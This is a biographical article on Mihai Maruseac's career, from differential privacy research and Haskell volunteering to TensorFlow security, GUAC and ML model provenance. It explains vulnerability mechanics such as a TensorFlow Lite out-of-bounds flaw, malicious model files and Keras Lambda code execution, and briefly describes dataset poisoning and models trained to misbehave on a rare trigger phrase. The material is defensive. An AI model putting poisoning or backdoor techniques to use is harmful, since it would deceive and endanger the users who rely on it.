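# Mihai Maruseac: from TensorFlow security to Google's Open Source Security Team and OpenAI

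## Education, privacy research and work for the Haskell community

Mihai Maruseac is a software engineer who works on the security of machine learning software and the open source code it depends on. He is a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI. Before that, he spent several years at Google, where he founded the security team for TensorFlow, Google's open source machine learning library, and later joined the Google Open Source Security Team. He also chairs the AI/ML working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation. He studied the mathematics of privacy and has volunteered in the Haskell programming language community for more than a decade.

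Few of these steps have exact public dates. Maruseac had finished his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Boston by mid-2017, and he worked at a privacy startup, LeapYear, before Google. His name is on a TensorFlow design proposal from May 2019, so he had probably joined Google by then. He gave a talk on TensorFlow security in 2022. In mid-2023 a group of Haskell volunteers introduced him as a member of Google's Open Source Security Team, so he had changed teams by then, probably not long before. He was still at Google in his speaker biographies for All Things Open in 2024 and the UC OSPO Network in 2025. By 2026 his profile on the Haskell discussion forum, under the user name mihaimaruseac, listed OpenAI as his employer and Google as a former one.

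Maruseac wrote most of his biographies himself. Conference sites print what speakers send them, and the speaker directory that hosts Sessionize's *Mihai Maruseac* profile disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of such entries. This is no reason to doubt the biographies, but their agreement with one another proves little because they are copies of one text. A co-author's publication list, patent records and the archives of the Haskell community provide better evidence for some parts of his career.

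Open source software has source code that anyone may read, change and share. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to crash it, read its data or take control of it. A CVE is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The software supply chain is all the code, data, tools and people that a finished piece of software or a model depends on. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A digital signature shows cryptographically that the holder of a certain key or identity vouched for a file. Provenance is a record of who made something, how and from what.

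### A doctorate in differential privacy

Maruseac took bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the Politehnica University of Bucharest. The source is the author note at the end of a journal article by Maruseac, Ghinita and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-preserving detection of anomalous phenomena in crowdsourced environmental sensing*, where he also describes his Boston doctorate as recent. His subject there was differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result changes little whether or not the data include any one person. The usual definition is

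Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single person's record, M is the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in both directions. The number ε, the privacy budget, sets how far apart the two probabilities may lie. At ε = 0 they are equal, so the result reveals nothing about any individual (and nothing about the data either).

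Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis, and the true count is 100. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. This maximum change is called the sensitivity of the query. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's width, or scale, is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, and the published figure falls within 2 of the true count about 63% of the time and within 6 about 95% of the time.

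If the hospital publishes 103 and the true count is 100, the noise was +3, which has a probability density of ¼·e^(−3/2), or about 0.056. If one patient had stayed out of the data, the true count would be 99 and the noise +4, with a density of ¼·e^(−2), or about 0.034. The ratio of these densities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is exactly the limit the definition allows. No other published figure would give a larger ratio, so an observer who began with even odds on whether that patient was in the data can become at most about 62% sure.

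Two queries on the same data at ε₁ and ε₂ together use ε₁ + ε₂ of the privacy budget, because otherwise an observer could repeat the same query many times and average out the noise. Queries on separate parts of the data, such as the counts in different city blocks, use only the larger of the two values.

The method adds noise of the same scale whether the answer is large or small. Noise of scale 2 hardly affects a count of 100 but makes a count of 3 useless. Much of Maruseac's research was on ways to get useful answers despite this.

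### The papers with Gabriel Ghinita

His main collaborator was Gabriel Ghinita, a database privacy researcher on the UMass Boston faculty. Ghinita's publication list contains eleven papers with Maruseac between 2014 and 2018, and Maruseac is first author of ten. Some cover topics other than differential privacy, including two on using graphics processors to speed up private information retrieval, a family of protocols that let someone fetch a record from a server without the server learning which record it was.

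The earliest is *Privacy-preserving publication of provenance workflows* (2014), which Maruseac wrote with Ghinita and R. Rughinis. A provenance workflow records how data move through a complex process, such as a scientific computation or a large organisation's document handling, and which operations change them. Other people need these records to understand a result, but the records can also reveal how a company synthesises a chemical or what someone did on a social network. Maruseac, Ghinita and Rughinis adapted techniques for sanitising spatial data with differential privacy to workflows, and in their experiments the sanitised records remained fairly useful for queries. The paper is only three pages long and is best read as a feasibility result. Its concern with the harm that publishing provenance can do makes it a slightly odd beginning for someone who later worked in supply chain security,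 which mostly tries to get more provenance published. Maruseac and Ghinita (2016) returned to the same material in *Privacy-Preserving Mining of Sequential Association Rules from Provenance Workflows* and looked for patterns in it.

*Differentially-private mining of moderately-frequent high-confidence association rules* (Maruseac and Ghinita, 2015) also covers pattern mining. An association rule has the form "records that contain A usually also contain B". Its support is the share of all records that contain both A and B, and its confidence is the share of records containing A that also contain B. Earlier private methods typically found only rules with a support above 50%, so they missed rules an analyst might want, such as those about rare diseases or luxury goods.

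A private method that first computes a noisy support for every combination of items spreads its privacy budget over a huge number of small counts. Maruseac and Ghinita skipped that step and sampled rules directly. They used the exponential mechanism, another standard tool of differential privacy, which picks an option at random with odds that grow exponentially with its score. They combined it with reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample in one pass over a long list without storing the list. In the journal version, *Precision-Enhanced Differentially-Private Mining of High-Confidence Association Rules* (2020), they reported that the method clearly outperformed existing ones on rules of low and moderate support.

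*Differentially-private mining of representative travel patterns* (Maruseac and Ghinita, 2016) won the best student paper award at the IEEE International Conference on Mobile Data Management. Maruseac and Ghinita wanted to help transport planners by extracting common routes from mobile phone users' location trails without exposing anyone's movements. Their algorithm, which again uses the exponential mechanism, samples candidate routes and consults the public road network to improve accuracy. The road map is a sensible choice because it contains no personal data, so consulting it uses no privacy budget.

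The 2017 article on environmental sensing gives the most detailed example of this work. During a forest fire, phone users send in temperature readings with their locations, and the authorities want a map of the areas where the temperature exceeds a threshold. A trusted collector, such as a phone company, gathers the readings, adds noise and publishes the result. Anyone can then draw a map at any resolution and threshold.

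An obvious approach is to lay a grid over the region, publish a noisy count of users and a noisy sum of temperatures for each cell, and divide one by the other. Maruseac and colleagues found that this gives nearly useless maps. The sum is the worse problem, since one user can change it by as much as M, the top of the measuring scale, and the noise has to grow to match. Cell size is a dilemma too. With small cells the noise swamps the few readings in each, while large cells hide where in the cell the readings come from. Writing both errors as functions of the number of cells per side, N, and minimising their total, the article arrives at

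N = √[ (εK/√2) · β(1 − β) · (n + s/M) ]

Here n and s are the noisy count and sum for the whole region, β is the share of the budget used for counts, and K is a constant that reflects how unevenly users are distributed. More users or a larger budget justify a finer grid.

The method then applies the same rule inside each cell, which produces a tree of ever smaller cells, deep where there are many users and shallow where there are few. Each level gets part of the remaining budget, and splitting stops at a maximum depth or when a cell's noisy count drops too low. The noise can be large. In the article's small example, four cells with true counts of 2, 1, 2 and 3 get noisy counts of 9, 2, 6 and −2. The method then corrects the counts in two steps. The first combines the independent estimates of each count, giving more weight to the less noisy one. The second adjusts the counts so that the children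 of every cell add up to their parent. Neither step uses the original readings, so neither uses any of the budget.

To decide whether a spot is too hot, the method lets every level of the tree vote. In one example T is 80. The largest cell over the spot has 30 users and a temperature sum of 1,050, an average of 35, and votes no. The next has 20 users and a sum of 1,700, an average of 85, and votes yes. The smallest has 8 users and a sum of 800, an average of 100, and also votes yes, so the spot counts as anomalous by two votes to one. The journal article's main addition to an earlier conference version is to give these votes unequal weights. A cell whose estimated average E lies below T gets weight zero. Any other cell gets

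w = 1 − V / [(E − T)² + V]

where V is the variance of the estimate. An average one standard deviation above the threshold thus has a weight of 0.5, and one three standard deviations above it a weight of 0.9.

Maruseac and colleagues tested the scheme on synthetic data and on taxi traces from Rome. They scored accuracy as the number of map cells above the threshold in both the true and noisy maps, divided by the number above the threshold in either, so 1 is perfect. On synthetic data, the weighted vote reached 1 with 20,000 users, while the unweighted vote needed far more users. Over a wide range of settings, weighted voting at ε = 0.3 beat unweighted voting at ε = 0.5, giving better maps with stronger privacy. The taxi results were better still because the readings were denser.

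These figures are good, but they measure only how little the noise disturbs the map, which could score perfectly even if the thermometers were inaccurate. The scheme also needs a collector whom everyone trusts with the raw data, and it covers only one round of reports. A real fire requires repeated rounds, which the paper leaves for later work because an adversary could correlate one round with the next.

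### LeapYear

After university, Maruseac worked on the same subject in industry at LeapYear Technologies, which built software that let analysts query sensitive databases and train models on them under differential privacy. He summarizes the job on his older GitHub profile, also under mihaimaruseac, as "Haskell+differential privacy+ML @ LeapYear".

Patents give some independent support for this. Patent Leaderboard's *Mihai Maruseac* page lists three that LeapYear obtained in 2019 with him as one of the inventors. They cover private processing and storage in databases, density plots, and queries about rank statistics such as medians. Medians are harder to release privately than counts, because in some datasets removing one person can move the median a long way, and enough noise to cover that worst case would obscure the answer. PatentPC's *Differentially Private Machine Learning Using a Random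 Forest Classifier* names him as an inventor on another LeapYear patent. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and each time a tree uses the data, it uses up some of the privacy budget. Two of the 2019 patents were granted in November, months after the TensorFlow proposal of May, but patents take a long time to be granted, so these dates do not show that he was still at LeapYear. By 2024, according to his Sessionize biography, the startup had become part of Snowflake, a cloud data company.

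### Volunteer work for Haskell

Haskell is a functional programming language. Its programs consist mostly of functions that compute a result without changing anything else, and before a program runs, the compiler checks that each function receives the kind of data it expects. The Haskell community is small, partly academic, and depends on volunteers for much of its infrastructure.

Maruseac's first documented role in the Haskell community was as an editor of the *Haskell Communities and Activities Report*. According to HaskellWiki's page on the report, it began at the 2001 Haskell workshop as a twice-yearly survey of who was doing what with the language. For each edition, the editors sent a call to the mailing lists. Research groups, companies and individual programmers replied with short summaries of their last six months and their plans for the next six, which the editors assembled into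 one document. In *Haskell Communities and Activities Report (25th ed., November 2013)*, Voigtlaender (2013) estimated that each contributor would need ten to fifteen minutes and offered reminders to people too busy to follow the lists.

Maruseac signed that announcement as co-editor. He at first shared the work with Janis Voigtländer, who was stepping down, and Alejandro Serrano Mena. Two years later Maruseac (2015) signed the *Haskell Communities and Activities Report (29th ed., November 2015)* alone, and he remained sole editor until the 34th and last edition in May 2018. He edited ten editions, six of them by himself, and did most of this while also writing the papers described above.

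He is also a curator of Stackage, which publishes sets of Haskell package versions that compile together. Package authors release new versions independently on Hackage, the archive where Haskell programmers publish their packages, so two packages that a program needs may require incompatible versions of a third. Stackage's curators review requests to add packages, build the whole set, find what breaks, and hold back or drop a package until its maintainer fixes it. This work is close to supply chain security, since developers who use a Stackage set rely on the curators' choice of versions.

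Maruseac's Haskell work came to include security explicitly in 2023, when he joined the Haskell Security Response Team. Fraser Tweedale, an engineer at Red Hat, founded this volunteer group within the Haskell Foundation and called for members that February. The five people chosen first met on 3 May. In its first report, the Haskell Security Response Team (2023) introduced Maruseac as a Stackage curator, a contributor to the build tool Stack, founder of the TensorFlow security team and a member of Google's Open Source Security Team. It also described him as a "former contributor" to the communities report, although he had edited ten editions.

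The team's main product is a database of security advisories, which are public notices of a vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix. Each advisory is a text file with a header that software can read, listing the package, the version range, a severity score and references. The team borrowed the design from the Rust language's database and adjusted it to match OSV, a common format for advisories across programming languages. A script converts every Haskell advisory to OSV, so security scanners that already read that format can use the advisories without extra work.

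The process for reporting a flaw depends on how serious it is. Anyone may submit a minor or historical flaw publicly, as a proposed change to the database, and the team reviews it there. Anyone who discovers a serious new flaw should report it to the team privately. According to the Haskell website's *Security* page, the team then considers how severe the flaw is, how many people use the library or tool, and whether it affects other languages too, in which case another group may already be responding. If the case warrants it, the team keeps the flaw under embargo while the maintainers prepare a fix, then publishes the advisory. It does this only for high-impact flaws because it lacks the people to do more.

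By mid-2025 the Haskell Security Response Team (2025) had kept two flaws in the same component under embargo for a year. It explained that the maintainers were cooperating and the more severe flaw was already partly mitigated, but that the repairs were complex and everyone was short of time. Haskell has few new cases compared with larger ecosystems, and the team published one advisory that quarter. At a meeting that season, its members and other attendees also rediscovered a flaw in older versions of Haskell's package installer that allowed dependency confusion, an attack in which a build tool fetches an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name.

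The tooling has grown faster than the list of advisories. *Overview of Haskell security tooling* (Di Folco, 2026) describes a command-line program, cabal-audit, that compares a project's dependencies with the database, and an add-on that runs the same check automatically on GitHub. Hackage's *Mihai Maruseac* page lists him as a maintainer of six of the team's libraries, including those that parse advisories and handle the OSV format. Hackage maintainers can release new versions of a library but did not necessarily write it. Gautier Di Folco, for example, wrote the library for package identifiers.

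Maruseac appears in the team's member list for April to June 2025, and the Haskell website's undated security page still lists him as one of six current members. He is probably still on the team, though a volunteer-run page can easily be out of date after someone changes jobs.

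## Building a security team for TensorFlow

Google's Brain research group created TensorFlow, which developers use to build, train and run machine learning models. Developers mostly write Python code, which passes tensors (numeric arrays with any number of dimensions) to C++ functions called kernels, which do most of the arithmetic. Each kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

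C++ makes the kernels fast but leaves memory safety to the programmer. If a Python program tries to read the tenth item in a list of five, Python stops with an error. A C++ program will often read whatever is in memory where the tenth item would be. An attacker who controls the index can crash the program or read its data, and if the program writes to that location, the attacker can sometimes take control of the program. Every kernel therefore has to check its inputs. Some of TensorFlow's Python functions check them too, but *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin et al., 2023) explains that a caller can bypass those functions and reach the kernels through a lower layer of generated code.

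Attackers can also use models. TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations and often keeps the learned parameters in a separate file, a checkpoint. The graph can read and write files, use the network and start other processes with the permissions of whoever runs it. An older version of TensorFlow's security policy compared running a model to running a Python program and advised users to run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A checkpoint alone can be dangerous. If a stored parameter determines whether the graph runs a harmless branch or a harmful one, whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose the harmful branch.

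### Filesystem plugins

Maruseac's first documented work on TensorFlow was a May 2019 design proposal about storage, not security. TensorFlow has to read and write models, checkpoints and datasets, which may be on a local disk or in a remote service such as Google Cloud or Hadoop. A registry matches the prefix of a file's address to the code that handles that type of storage. In a talk that Class Central lists as an internal training session for the TensorFlow team, Maruseac explained that every build had to include the code for every storage system, whether or not the user needed it, and that the implementations followed different rules.

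His solution was to turn each implementation into a plugin, a separate library that TensorFlow loads when it is needed. On loading a plugin, TensorFlow calls a function in it with a fixed name. That function registers four tables of pointers to the plugin's own functions, one for the filesystem and one for each of three kinds of file. Each table comes with version numbers and a size. TensorFlow then makes these checks:

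1. The address prefix must be a valid string.
2. The binary interface versions must match, or TensorFlow refuses the plugin. If a new version swapped two arguments of the read function, for example, an old plugin would mistake a position in the file for a number of bytes.
3. The versions of the function list should match too, but a difference here only produces a warning, since the plugin may just lack a newer feature.
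4. The plugin must contain all required functions. One that can open a file for reading must also be able to read it.

If the plugin passes, TensorFlow copies the tables and registers it, and the rest of the library can use it without changes.

Maruseac also wrote about 2,000 lines of tests that could be run on any new filesystem. The tests exposed 23 bugs in the implementation for Linux and similar systems. One bug let a program open a directory as if it were a file, and the error appeared only when the program tried to read from it.

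The project accepted the proposal in June 2019. That November, Maruseac (2019) added one small part of the design in a code change, *Implement modular POSIX filesystem support for memory mapped files*. He signed it with a google.com address, which is stronger evidence than the proposal that he worked at Google. The plugin loader later became part of TensorFlow's public interface, and TensorFlow's *tf.experimental.register_filesystem_plugin* documents it as an experimental feature.

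### His role in the security team

The evidence that Maruseac founded the security team comes mostly from him. He writes in his Sessionize biography that he "created and led" it, and in his Scientific Python forum profile (mihaimaruseac) that he also temporarily led open source TensorFlow as a whole. He gives no dates in either, and Google has not publicly confirmed either claim.

The claim about the security team has some indirect support. TensorFlow's older policy mentions a "small security team" that received reports, and Maruseac spoke publicly about the project's security in 2022. The Haskell volunteers also introduced him as the team's founder, though they probably relied on his own account. The profile is the only evidence that he led open source TensorFlow. That claim is plausible, and modest because it says he led the project "temporarily", but this could mean anything from a few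 weeks of covering for someone to a year in charge.

TensorFlow published security advisories before Maruseac's first documented work there. An early copy of its advisory list has entries numbered from 2018, including at least six for that year. So he probably did not start the practice of publishing advisories, though he may have built the security team.

The advisories are also a poor measure of his personal contribution. They credit the people who found each flaw, not the engineers who fixed it, and they name no one for flaws that the project found itself. Exploit-Intel, a site that collects vulnerability records, misleadingly labels 110 entries under his name as "exploits", though the texts describe flaws in TensorFlow and their fixes. The entries may reflect his work on patches or advisories, but they do not show that he found the flaws or wrote attacks.

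### From a report to an advisory

Under the older policy, a researcher who found a flaw emailed the team a technical description, a way to reproduce the problem and an account of what an attacker could gain. The team confirmed the flaw and judged its severity. If it knew of other services built on TensorFlow whose operators had to act before publication, it warned them. It then drafted a private advisory and prepared a fix.

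The team next copied the fix, where possible, to every release up to a year old. Many users stay on an older version because a new one might break their code, and without this step they would have to choose between stability and security. The team then published the patched releases and the advisory together. It released fixes for serious flaws sooner and held the rest for the next quarterly release, so advisories came out in large batches. Of the 2021 advisories, 58 describe flaws fixed in version 2.6 and 34 describe flaws fixed in version 2.7.

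One example is CVE-2020-15211, a vulnerability in TensorFlow Lite, the version of the library for phones and other small devices. A TensorFlow Lite model contains one or more subgraphs, each with its own array of tensors. Operators in a subgraph refer to their inputs and outputs by position in that array, starting from 0. Some operators have optional inputs, and the file format marks a missing one with the position −1.

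The code that checked a model as it loaded therefore had to accept −1. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-cvpc-8phh-8f45* (2020), it accepted −1 for every operator, including those without optional inputs, and even for outputs. These operators then used −1 as an ordinary position.

If position 0 of the array is at memory address 1,000 and each entry takes up 100 bytes, position 3 is at 1,300. Position −1 is at 900, before the start of the array, where the program may keep something unrelated. A malicious model with −1 as an input made TensorFlow Lite read from that address, and one with −1 as an output made it write there.

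The attacker could not choose any other address, since −1 always leads to the same place relative to the array. This limited the damage, and the flaw has a severity score of 4.8 out of 10. Users who could not upgrade could add a check to their loading code that accepted −1 only where an operator had an optional tensor. The project advised against relying on such a check because it is easy to get wrong.

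*CVE-2020-15211*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists six code changes that fixed the flaw. The project released the fix in five versions at once, from 1.15.4 to 2.3.1. The advisory and the CVE both appeared on 25 September 2020. The Aivul Team at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, was credited with discovering the flaw.

### Fuzzing

Reading code is a slow way to find missing checks in a library with so many kernels. Fuzzing automates the search by feeding software many generated inputs and watching for failures. Pak (2021) explained on the TensorFlow blog how to add fuzz tests for the library's Python functions. The tests use Atheris, a fuzzing engine for Python, and run on OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open source projects.

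Atheris is coverage-guided, meaning it tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps and varies inputs that reach new parts, so it gradually gets past the early checks that would reject purely random data. The test can be very short because it only has to pass the generated data to one TensorFlow function, and OSS-Fuzz detects and reports any failure. For functions that need structured input, a helper class turns the data into values such as lists of integers or true-or-false values. Developers can combine the fuzzer with a sanitizer, a tool that catches illegal memory access even when the program would otherwise have kept running.

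One of Pak's examples is a fuzzer for SparseCountSparseOutput, a function that counts values in tensors. TensorFlow's advisory list shows how hard it was to make even this one function safe. The project found a crash in the function and fixed it in version 2.5. Qihoo 360 then found an out-of-bounds read, fixed in 2.7, and a researcher at the University of Virginia found two more flaws, fixed in 2.8. The function takes several tensors that must be consistent with one another, and a fuzz test can miss a flaw if it never generates the right combination of inputs.

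*Enhancing TensorFlow Security*, Maruseac's talk at the 2022 openSUSE Conference, also covered fuzzing, along with code transformations, which are systematic changes to source code. The talk explained why machine learning needs security practices and how the TensorFlow developers applied these two. Fuzzing finds one instance of a mistake, and a systematic change can remove the same mistake elsewhere. The advisory list has a case of this kind from early 2022, when an outsider reported an insecure temporary file and the project searched its code for similar cases and fixed those too.

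IvySyn, the system that Christou and Jin built with colleagues at Brown and Columbia, was an outside test of the framework. Earlier fuzzers started from the Python functions. Python does not require programmers to declare what type of data a function takes, so experts had to describe valid inputs by hand. C++ does require it, and Christou and colleagues therefore started from the kernels:

1. IvySyn searches TensorFlow's source code for kernels, leaves out those that share data with other code, and adds a fuzzing wrapper to the rest.
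2. It runs the developers' own test suites. When a test reaches a kernel, the wrapper takes over and calls the kernel repeatedly with altered inputs of the correct types.
3. It records the inputs that cause a crash.
4. It works out which Python function leads to that kernel and writes a short Python program that reproduces the crash.

The last step saves developers from having to establish whether anyone could trigger the flaw from outside. In one example, IvySyn fuzzed the kernel that calculates edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. It supplied a huge negative number as a position, and the kernel wrote outside its allocated memory. The resulting Python program triggers the flaw by passing six input tensors to TensorFlow's edit distance function.

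IvySyn helped developers find and fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and its main rival, PyTorch, and led to 39 CVEs. IvySyn was an early prototype, and TensorFlow had already fixed hundreds of flaws by then, so the project's own searches had clearly missed many. However, IvySyn shows only that an input crashes a kernel, not that an attacker could use the crash to take over a real application.

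### What the number of vulnerabilities means

The vulnerability tracker stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* page has these yearly totals:

| Year | CVEs |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 |
| 2020 | 35 |
| 2021 | 201 |
| 2022 | 164 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| 2024 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 |

The count in TensorFlow's own list is close, with 200 advisories for 2021 and, in a later copy, 170 for 2022. Christou and colleagues count more than 280 CVEs related to memory safety over those two years.

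Weak code is part of the explanation. Many flaws were simple omissions, such as a kernel not checking for an empty tensor or a zero. But TensorFlow was probably not unusual, since Christou and colleagues found similar flaws in PyTorch.

People were also searching hard for vulnerabilities. Of the first 59 advisories for 2022, 30 covered flaws the project found itself. Qihoo 360 researchers are credited on 16, and one University of Virginia researcher on 11, including one shared with Qihoo 360. Over the whole year, 42 advisories credit Christou or Jin. The project found at least some of its flaws by fuzzing. According to the text of one 2022 entry, copied in ManageEngine's *CVE-2022-23594*, fuzzing uncovered a group of flaws and there may be more.

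The number of advisories in 2021 also depended on how the project grouped flaws, and could have been much lower for the same code. Version 2.5 fixed 15 divisions by zero in different parts of TensorFlow Lite, all reported by Qihoo 360, and each got its own advisory. A few months later, a single advisory covered division by zero in "most convolution operators".

The definition of a vulnerability was probably the largest factor in TensorFlow's high number of advisories. The older policy counted any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way". About a third of the 2022 advisories concern failures of CHECK, a C++ safeguard that stops the program when a condition does not hold. An attacker who can trigger such a failure can take a service offline, but cannot use it to read data or run code. Another project might have treated many of these as ordinary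 bugs, so the high total is only weak evidence that TensorFlow was more dangerous than other frameworks. It is fairly good evidence that TensorFlow's developers were willing to publish their mistakes.

### The fall after 2022

Of the 22 CVEs in 2023, 21 appeared in late March, and there were almost none after that. No public statement explains the sudden drop.

The best candidate is a change in TensorFlow's security policy. The current version recognises a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use that the policy describes as safe, which excludes loading an untrusted model. Memory corruption in an operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign model of the kind used in production, and the project asks reporters to demonstrate this on one of Alphabet's published models. A model that brings down a server it shares with other models does not count either. A flaw in decoding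 PNG images or CSV files still counts, since users may safely accept those from strangers.

Under these rules CVE-2020-15211 would probably not qualify, because the attacker has to get someone to load a malicious model. This reasoning is partly sound, since someone who can make you run a graph of their choice can already read your files, and a memory error gives them little extra. But people do download models from strangers. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), presented at Black Hat Europe, compared collections of models to app stores and argued that a malicious developer could make even trivial bugs in a framework dangerous. The team's tool altered the structure of saved models while keeping them valid. It produced models for 66 known TensorFlow CVEs and found six new flaws.

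The dates fit the policy explanation only loosely. The new wording was in place by April 2024, but the policy does not give the date of the change. Alternatively, the easy flaws may have run out, researchers may have lost interest, or the team may have shrunk. Maruseac had moved to another team by mid-2023, although nothing connects his move to the decline.

Researchers were still reporting null pointer errors and floating-point exceptions in TensorFlow on huntr, a bug bounty platform, in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the flaws had not run out. Such crashes had earned advisories before, but these reports now have statuses such as "informative", "not applicable" or "spam". Some may have been invalid or duplicates, but they suggest that the project had stopped treating such crashes as vulnerabilities. A narrower definition of a vulnerability is the simplest explanation for such a sudden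 drop.

The new definition led to a public disagreement in 2024 over Keras, an interface that many people use to build TensorFlow models. Keras lets developers put arbitrary Python code into a model as a "Lambda layer", and versions before 2.13 ran that code when a user loaded the model. Google considered this covered by its documentation and therefore not a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center, a US-based centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, replied in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that many people who download models from sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle may not know that a model can run code. It issued a CVE anyway, to give users a clear reason to upgrade.

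## Applying software supply chain security to AI at Google

People who download a model from a stranger usually know little about who made it or how. In his next job at Google, Maruseac worked on this problem, first for ordinary software and later for models.

Google created its Open Source Security Team in 2020 because software supply chain attacks were increasing. Google (2023) reported that some of the team's engineers work full-time with the maintainers of critical open source projects. In an interview with Reproducible Builds (2022), a team member also listed automated security ratings for projects, fuzzing services, work on the Linux kernel and rewards for developers who improve security.

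Maruseac had probably joined the Open Source Security Team by October 2022, earlier than the Haskell volunteers' mid-2023 introduction suggests. The Record's *Google announces GUAC open source project on software supply chains* credits that month's announcement of GUAC, which the team helped to create, to him, Brandon Lum and Isaac Hepworth. After dealing with flaws in a single framework, TensorFlow, he worked with GUAC on tracing what any piece of software contains and where it came from. By 2024, according to his All Things Open biography, he had moved on to the machine learning supply chain, though he still called himself a GUAC maintainer in his 2025 biography for the UC OSPO Network.

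### GUAC

GUAC, the Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition, joins supply chain records into a searchable graph. An artifact is any file that goes into or comes out of software development, such as a program, a dataset or a model. Google built GUAC with the security company Kusari, Purdue University and Citi.

Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, shows why such a tool is useful. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper that Maruseac co-authored, explains that many developers did not know their programs contained Log4j because it was an indirect dependency, sometimes twelve layers down.

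The main records that go into GUAC are software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, and SLSA provenance, which describes how a build system made a file. GUAC also takes in vulnerability databases and security ratings. Google's *Announcing GUAC great pairing with SLSA* (2022) describes four stages:

1. Collection: GUAC connects to public databases, a company's own repositories and commercial data sources.
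2. Ingestion: it extracts the packages, files, repositories, vulnerabilities and developers that the records mention.
3. Collation: it gives each of these a single identity, so that two records about the same package lead to the same point in the graph, and links the points.
4. Query: a user asks about one point, and GUAC follows the links from it.

A query about a program can return the SBOM, provenance and known vulnerabilities of the program and everything it depends on. It can also reveal gaps, as in an example from GUAC's *What is Known and Unknown about your Software Supply Chain*, where a query finds an SBOM for a package but no SLSA attestation.

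GUAC's answers depend on the quality of its records. Google's *Announcing the launch of GUAC v0.1* (2023) acknowledged that SBOMs are often incomplete, inaccurate or contradictory, and that GUAC uses rules of thumb to fill the gaps. Such guesses may be good enough for a search but not for an audit. According to GUAC's documentation, each dependency link therefore includes a justification and its source, so users can check the basis for an answer.

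GUAC (2025) reached version 1.0 in June 2025 as an OpenSSF project.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

To poison a dataset is to plant examples in it that make a model learn something harmful. Suppose a company discovers that someone has poisoned a public collection of customer reviews. It uses five models and searches the graph for the dataset's hash:

| Model | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The company trained it on the reviews | Found in one step |
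| B | Engineers fine-tuned A on other data | Found through A |
| C | Engineers compressed B to run on phones | Found through A and B |
| D | The company trained it on a cleaned copy of the reviews | Found only if someone recorded where the copy came from |
| E | An engineer downloaded it without any provenance | Not found |

A search of the training settings for the dataset's name would find A but miss B and C, since nobody used the reviews directly to make them. D is harder to find because cleaning the dataset changes its hash. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend giving every transformed dataset its own provenance document with a link to the original. E may well be poisoned too, so the company has to treat a missing record as a warning. The query gives the company a list of models to test or retrain, but it cannot show whether the poison changed any model's behaviour.

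Maruseac (2025) proposed this kind of search in *From Model to Trust*, a talk at the SciPy conference. He wanted to combine signatures, SLSA records, AI bills of materials and model cards (short public descriptions of models), and analyse them with tools such as GUAC. He presented his work as the foundation for such searches, so they were still largely a plan in mid-2025.

### The argument for provenance

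In October 2023, Maruseac and his colleagues Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato argued for applying these tools to models in a post on Google's security blog. Their premise was that using a model requires trusting it, as with any other program, because a tampered model could run malicious code, leak data or spread misinformation.

Inspecting the finished model is not enough to rule this out. Maruseac, Meiklejohn and Lodato compared it to searching for malware by reverse engineering a program. In the 2024 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues argued that models are even harder to inspect than programs. A model's behaviour depends on a vast set of numerical weights that no human can read, and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains one rare phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss it.

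Users therefore need to know how a model was made, and the software industry already has tools for recording this. Training turns code and data into a model much as a build turns source code and dependencies into a program, so training can count as a build, with the data as a dependency. The post proposed SLSA for recording how a model was made and Sigstore for signatures. On the same day, Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced Google's first prototypes for using both with models in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*.

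The argument is strong for dangers in a model's weights but weaker for code hidden in a model file, which scanners can often find. The post was also optimistic about how much already worked. It said that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, but that it did need more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. The ready-made option was to train on an existing build service such as GitHub Actions, but this suited only models that did not need GPUs or other accelerators, which excluded practically all large models.

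Maruseac focused more on the differences in a January 2024 talk at NIST, the US standards agency. In the slides, Google (2024) repeated that there was no need to "reinvent the wheel", but noted that AI developers work with massive datasets, change things rapidly, and mix data, code, settings and models. The April paper covers these differences in detail and describes Google's own practice. Its nine authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show how much Maruseac wrote.

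### SLSA for a training run

SLSA sets out controls for build systems, arranged in levels of increasing strictness, and a format for the provenance these systems produce. Applied to a training run, as the post and the paper propose, the record would include:

- the hash of the finished model
- the training code
- the training framework, such as TensorFlow, and its version
- the datasets and any pretrained model the run started from
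- the system that ran the training and the account that started it

If someone later finds a bug in a version of the framework, its users can look up which models they need to retrain.

At the higher levels, the system must produce the record in an environment that the person starting the run does not control. Otherwise a dishonest developer could leave a dataset off the list. Ordinary build services meet this requirement by running each build in isolation. Training is harder to isolate because it takes a long time, needs special hardware and often lets engineers add data or code partway through.

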